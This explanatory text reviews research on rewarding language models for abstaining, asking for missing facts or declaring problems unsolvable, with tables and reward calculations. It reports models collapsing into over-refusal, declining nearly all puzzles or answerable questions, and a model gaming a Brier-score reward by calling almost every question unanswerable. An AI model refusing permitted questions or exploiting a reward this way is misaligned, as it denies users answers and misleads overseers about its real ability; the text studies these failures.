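Here a is 1 if the final reply is right, including a correct abstention, and 0 otherwise. The reasoning has n sentences, and k is the position of the first one that mentions missing information, as judged by another language model. Suppose a model first mentions the missing information in sentence 5 and correctly abstains after 20 sentences. Its reward is 1 − 0.375, or 0.625. If it correctly abstains after 6 sentences instead, its reward is about 0.92.

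The researchers trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion on a set of questions, about 60 percent of them unanswerable. The models' abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose by 17.5 percentage points on average according to the results section, although the abstract gives the gain as 14.7 percent. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, and the reasoning became 44 percent shorter.

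A simpler reward that gave credit only for correct replies also made all four models abstain more, and lowered accuracy by only 2 points. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from giving any credit for correct abstentions. The extra term mostly reduced how much text the models wrote. The prompts in training and testing included a warning that information might be missing, so the results may not carry over to ordinary prompts.

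### Building problems that contradict themselves

These experiments rewarded abstention. Peng and colleagues used a reward that is closer to the question of no-solution answers, because it gives credit for saying that no one can solve a problem. To use it, they needed problems that look normal but contain contradictions.

For mathematics, they started from problems in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. They kept only problems that a strong DeepSeek model could solve with every step written out. The same model then planned a contradiction, either by adding a condition that conflicts with the others or by changing a step so that it breaks a basic rule of mathematics. A language model rewrote the problem to include the contradiction while keeping the original style and difficulty.

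Next, the researchers had DeepSeek R1 look for the contradiction without help. If it failed, they showed it the plan and asked again. They discarded any problem that R1 still didn't label unsolvable, and checked the final test problems by hand.

One altered problem asks for the largest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 when any one digit changes to 1. That number is 5,694. Dividing it by 1,000 gives a quotient of 5 and a remainder of 694, which add up to 699. The altered version requires 699 and 5,694 to leave the same remainder when divided by 7, but 699 leaves 6 and 5,694 leaves 3, so no number meets all the conditions. A model has to solve most of the original problem before it can find the conflict, and one that skips the last check will confidently answer 699.

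For puzzles, a program could prove that no solution existed. In a maze, for instance, it blocked a square that every route passed through, then searched the whole maze to confirm that no route remained. The training set had 348 solvable and 289 unsolvable problems.

The researchers varied the training problems and the half-point penalty for calling a solvable problem unsolvable. The table gives results for two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, after 120 training steps.

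| Training | 4B: solvable problems solved (%) | 4B: unsolvable problems detected (%) | 1.7B: solvable problems solved (%) | 1.7B: unsolvable problems detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 38.8 | 23.0 | 41.7 |
| Solvable problems only, no penalty | 57.7 | 62.6 | 22.2 | 68.8 |
| Solvable problems only, with penalty | 65.2 | 44.4 | 26.5 | 4.2 |
| Both kinds, no penalty | 60.6 | 84.8 | 21.6 | 85.0 |
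| Both kinds, with penalty | 62.6 | 81.5 | 24.2 | 74.2 |

Both models detected the most unsolvable problems when the training set contained some. With further training, the larger model detected 87.5 percent of them and solved 69.4 percent of the solvable problems. It gained less on competition mathematics, where detection rose from 14.8 to 40.4 percent. Gemini 3 Pro detected only 21.2 percent of the unsolvable competition problems but solved 95 percent of the solvable ones, so being good at mathematics evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will check whether a problem makes sense.

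In the second row of the table, both Qwen models detected more unsolvable problems after training only on solvable ones. This does not fit the theory that such training teaches models to force a solution. A Llama model given the same kind of training does fit the theory, as its detection rate fell from 34.6 to 4.1 percent. The effect therefore depends on the model, and perhaps on how often it already calls problems unsolvable. The smaller Qwen model almost stopped calling problems unsolvable when the training set had only solvable problems and a half-point penalty for each false "unsolvable", so that answer could only lose points.

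A high detection rate can also be misleading. Before training, the smaller Qwen model called 85.6 percent of the easy unsolvable mazes unsolvable, but it solved none of the solvable ones. After training with the penalty and only solvable problems, it detected no unsolvable mazes and still solved none of the solvable ones. It had probably been calling most mazes unsolvable without working out which ones were. To distinguish this from real detection, researchers need to report how often a model wrongly calls a solvable problem unsolvable. The share of solvable problems it solves isn't enough, because that figure counts false claims of impossibility and ordinary mistakes alike as failures.

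### How large the penalty should be

Peng and colleagues justify the penalty with a short calculation. Suppose a model believes that a problem is unsolvable with probability p, and that it can solve a solvable problem with probability ε. An attempt earns a point only if the problem is solvable and the model gets it right, so its average reward is

(1 − p)ε

Declaring the problem unsolvable earns 1 point if that is true and ρ points if it is false, where ρ is zero or negative. The average is

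p + (1 − p)ρ

The attempt has the higher average when (1 − p)(ε − ρ) is greater than p, or

p < (ε − ρ) / (1 + ε − ρ)

For a weak model with ε at 0.1 and no penalty, the threshold is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, so the model should attempt a problem only if it is at least 91 percent sure that a solution exists. It could therefore end up calling every problem unsolvable, and would then get no practice at solving. With a penalty ρ of −0.5, the threshold rises to 0.6/1.6, or 0.375.

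The threshold also depends on the model's ability. The larger Qwen model initially solved about 43 percent of the solvable test problems, which gives a threshold of about 0.30 without the penalty and 0.48 with it. About 45 percent of the training problems were unsolvable, so if the model couldn't tell the two kinds apart, it would do best to call every problem unsolvable when there is no penalty and to attempt every problem when there is one.

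In practice, the model trained without the penalty didn't collapse. It solved 60.6 percent of the solvable problems, only 2 percentage points less than the model trained with it. The calculation treats p and ε as fixed, but a model in training can learn to tell the two kinds of problem apart. Once p is close to 0 for solvable problems and 1 for unsolvable ones, the exact threshold hardly matters.

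A larger penalty did more harm than good. After 40 training steps, the larger Qwen model detected 75.8 percent of unsolvable problems with ρ at −0.5, 72.0 percent at −1 and 69.4 percent at −2. Over the same range, the share of solvable problems it solved rose only from 47.0 to 47.9 percent. Most of the drop in detection came from mazes and Hitori, a number puzzle. Detection in competition mathematics fell by only about 2 points.

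### Hard problems and impossible ones

A model also needs a suitable reply when a problem has a solution that it can't find. Peng and colleagues let it say that the problem is beyond its capabilities, and gave this reply a reward of

λ(τ − β)

where β is the share of the model's attempts at the problem that succeeded, τ is a target success rate and λ is a positive constant. If the target is 0.6 and two of eight attempts succeed, the reward is 0.35λ. If seven succeed, it is −0.275λ. Admitting defeat therefore brings a reward only on problems that the model solves less often than the target. The researchers raise the target towards 1 during training, so the reward eventually extends to problems that the model solves most of the time.

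Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, use a similar idea. Their basic reward is 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". They then adjust how strongly training favors "I don't know" by

1 − 2p

where p is here the share of the model's attempted answers that were correct. If one attempt in four is correct, the adjustment is 0.5 in favor of declining, and if three in four are correct, it is 0.5 against. This beat the fixed reward on 17 of 31 test sets. The researchers ran each training method only once, so such a narrow lead could be chance.

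Both rewards measure difficulty by how often the model fails. A model fails equally often on a problem with no solution and on a solvable problem far beyond its ability, so it can't learn to tell them apart from either reward. To learn the difference, it needs training data that labels which problems are unsolvable.

### Credit for saying what is missing

A reward for "I don't know" gives the same credit whether a model has found a flaw in the question or given up. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) addressed this in *Abstain-R1* by splitting the reward. For an unanswerable question, the model gets 0.3 points for "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it correctly explains what prevents an answer. One problem defines a number x and asks for x² + y, so the model has to say that y is undefined to get the full point. A second language model checks the explanation against a reference.

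A model can also earn the full point for an explanation that uses a contradiction to show that no solution exists. But as in the training by Shi and colleagues, it has to put "I don't know" in its answer box, even when it can prove that the problem is impossible.

For an answerable question, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing, and "I don't know" loses up to 1 point. The researchers first trained Qwen 2.5 3B on about 4,600 example responses. They then trained it using RLVR with the split reward, on a set of questions of which roughly 30 percent were unanswerable. The table compares three penalty sizes for declining an answerable question.

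| Version | Unanswerable questions declined (%) | Unanswerable questions declined with a correct explanation (%) | Answerable questions declined (%) | Answerable questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.4 | 0.6 | 18.8 | 48.8 |
| No penalty | 82.4 | 63.8 | 36.2 | 46.1 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 63.9 | 50.4 | 22.8 | 57.1 |
| Penalty of 1 | 68.1 | 55.1 | 20.4 | 57.2 |

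Without a penalty, the model declined unanswerable questions most often, but it also declined more than a third of the answerable ones. This version looks best in the second and third columns alone, even though it refused answerable questions most often. With a penalty of 1 point, it wrongly declined only slightly more often than before training, and its accuracy was higher.

The model seems to have learned to explain mostly from the example responses in its initial training, and the split reward then improved this somewhat. When the researchers removed the credit for explanations, the model still gave a correct explanation for 50.2 percent of unanswerable questions, compared with 55.1 percent under the full reward. Without the initial training on example responses, the figure was only 8.5 percent.

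Including unanswerable questions in training mattered much more. A version trained without them answered 67.5 percent of answerable questions correctly, the highest share in that comparison, but declined only 4.4 percent of unanswerable ones. A developer who measures only correct answers might therefore prefer to leave unanswerable questions out of the training set. The result agrees with what Peng and colleagues found for the Llama model.

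The untrained model could already do much of this when given a few examples. It declined 59.2 percent of unanswerable questions when the prompt included four answerable questions and one unanswerable question, each with a suitable response. Examples worked much better here than the scoring rules Mohamadi and colleagues put in their prompts, although the models and questions were different.

### Asking, answering conditionally or declining

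When a question lacks a fact, asking for that fact may be more useful than saying "I don't know." *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks five kinds of reply and gives each a different reward. The table applies this scheme to a made-up question that says a baker sells 20 loaves and asks how much money the baker takes in.

| Kind of reply | Example | Reward |
|---|---|---|
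| Asks for the missing fact | "What does one loaf cost?" | 1.0 |
| Gives a conditional answer | "20 times the price of a loaf." | 0.6 |
| Abstains | "There isn't enough information." | 0.3 |
| Makes an assumption openly | "If a loaf costs $3, then $60." | −0.3 |
| Invents the fact silently | "$60." | −1.0 |

To create training problems, the researchers had a language model identify how each condition in an ordinary problem contributes to the answer, then remove an essential condition or make it vague. The resulting 120,000 problems made up about 30 percent of the training questions.

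The researchers tested the models on 274 other problems that people had checked. An AI judge sorted each reply into one of the five kinds, and the scores were averaged. Qwen3 8B scored 22.81 before reinforcement learning. Training only on complete problems with correct answers lowered its score to 8.66, training that gave credit for "I don't know" raised it to 48.72, and training with the five-level reward raised it to 51.73.

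Most of the gain therefore came from crediting any suitable reply to an incomplete question. The further 3 points for the five-level reward are hard to interpret because the test ranked replies the same way the reward did. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests with independent scoring. The five-level reward did preserve more ordinary ability than training with "I don't know". Accuracy on school mathematics was 91.5 percent with the five-level reward, 88.0 percent with "I don't know", and 93.9 percent with training only on complete problems.

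In shorter training runs, raising the share of incomplete problems from 10 to 50 percent increased the test score from 28.28 to 53.19 but lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 92.5 to 82.1 percent. The model quickly learned to abstain during training, but questions and conditional answers became common only later.

This ranking suits requests with missing facts better than impossible requests. If a shopper wants an 8K television and the product sheet lists none, the chatbot has no missing fact to ask about. It might usefully ask whether the shopper would accept 4K, but it should say "none" first. A model rewarded most for asking questions could delay the bad news with a question whose answer makes no difference. A reward for no-solution answers would need to give full credit for a correct, direct "none" and less for a question that avoids it.

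### When models decline almost everything

Rewards that encourage abstention can make a model abstain too often. In the logic puzzle experiment, Mohamadi and colleagues also tried larger penalties for wrong answers. With a penalty of 20 points, the model learned to decline every puzzle, although all of them had solutions. With a penalty of 10, it was declining 97 percent of the easier puzzles after about 80 training steps. By step 300, it declined only about 10 percent of the easier puzzles but still declined more than 95 percent of the harder ones.

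Both episodes fit the threshold that Kalai and colleagues give, under which a model should answer only if it is more than about 95 percent confident when the penalty is 20, or 91 percent when it is 10. The model trained without a penalty was right about 85 percent of the time, so a similarly able model would do best to decline every puzzle if it couldn't tell easy ones from hard ones. At a penalty of 10, the model apparently learned to pick out the easier puzzles before it had stopped answering. If a model declines every time, all its replies earn the same reward, and training has no successful answer to reinforce.

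*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* reports a similar collapse with a different cause. The researchers trained Qwen3 4B on questions about sets of short texts. They removed two texts from each set at random, which left some questions without the evidence needed to answer them. The model gave an answer and a confidence level, and some versions of the reward depended only on how well the two matched.

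One of these rewards used the Brier score. The reward was −(1 − c)² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one, where c is the model's stated confidence from 0 to 1. A model with a 70 percent chance of being right does best by stating 70 percent confidence, which earns −0.21 on average. But it can earn almost zero, the maximum reward, by stating almost no confidence in a reply that is sure to be marked wrong, such as "unanswerable".

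The model learned to abstain on 94.5 percent of questions under the Brier reward and 95.2 percent under a similar logarithmic reward. In most of these replies, it claimed that the question was unanswerable. It abstained on more than 90 percent of even the easy questions, up from less than 1 percent before training. Such a model would correctly identify most questions whose evidence had been removed, but its claims that a question was unanswerable would be almost useless because it made them about nearly every question.

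Adding 1 point for a correct answer removes the incentive. If a model has a probability q of being right and states that probability honestly, its average reward becomes

q − q(1 − q) = q²

The average reward is never below zero, so an honest attempt is at least as good as a deliberate failure. After training with this reward, Qwen3 abstained on 12.5 percent of questions, close to its rate of 13.3 percent before training. Doubling the weight on the Brier score changes the average reward to q(2q − 1), which is negative when q is below one half. Abstention then rose to 29.2 percent overall, with a rate of only 3.3 percent on easy questions but 52.6 percent on hard ones.

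Rewarding only correct answers had the opposite effect, cutting abstention to 2.8 percent. The same model, trained on the same questions, abstained on anywhere from 3 to 95 percent of them depending on the reward. No raters took part. The researchers leave open whether a model that lacks evidence should abstain or guess with low confidence.

Preference labels can also make a model decline too often. Pan and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on pairs in which "I don't know" was preferred to a wrong answer to a question the model couldn't answer. On one test that mixed known and unknown facts, the tuned model's accuracy was 69.6 percent, compared with more than 87 percent for the other methods, because it declined too many questions. In pairs of this kind, "I don't know" is never the worse reply. Teaching a model to give correct no-solution answers would therefore require some pairs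 in which a true "none" is preferred to an invented solution and others in which a real solution is preferred to a false "none".
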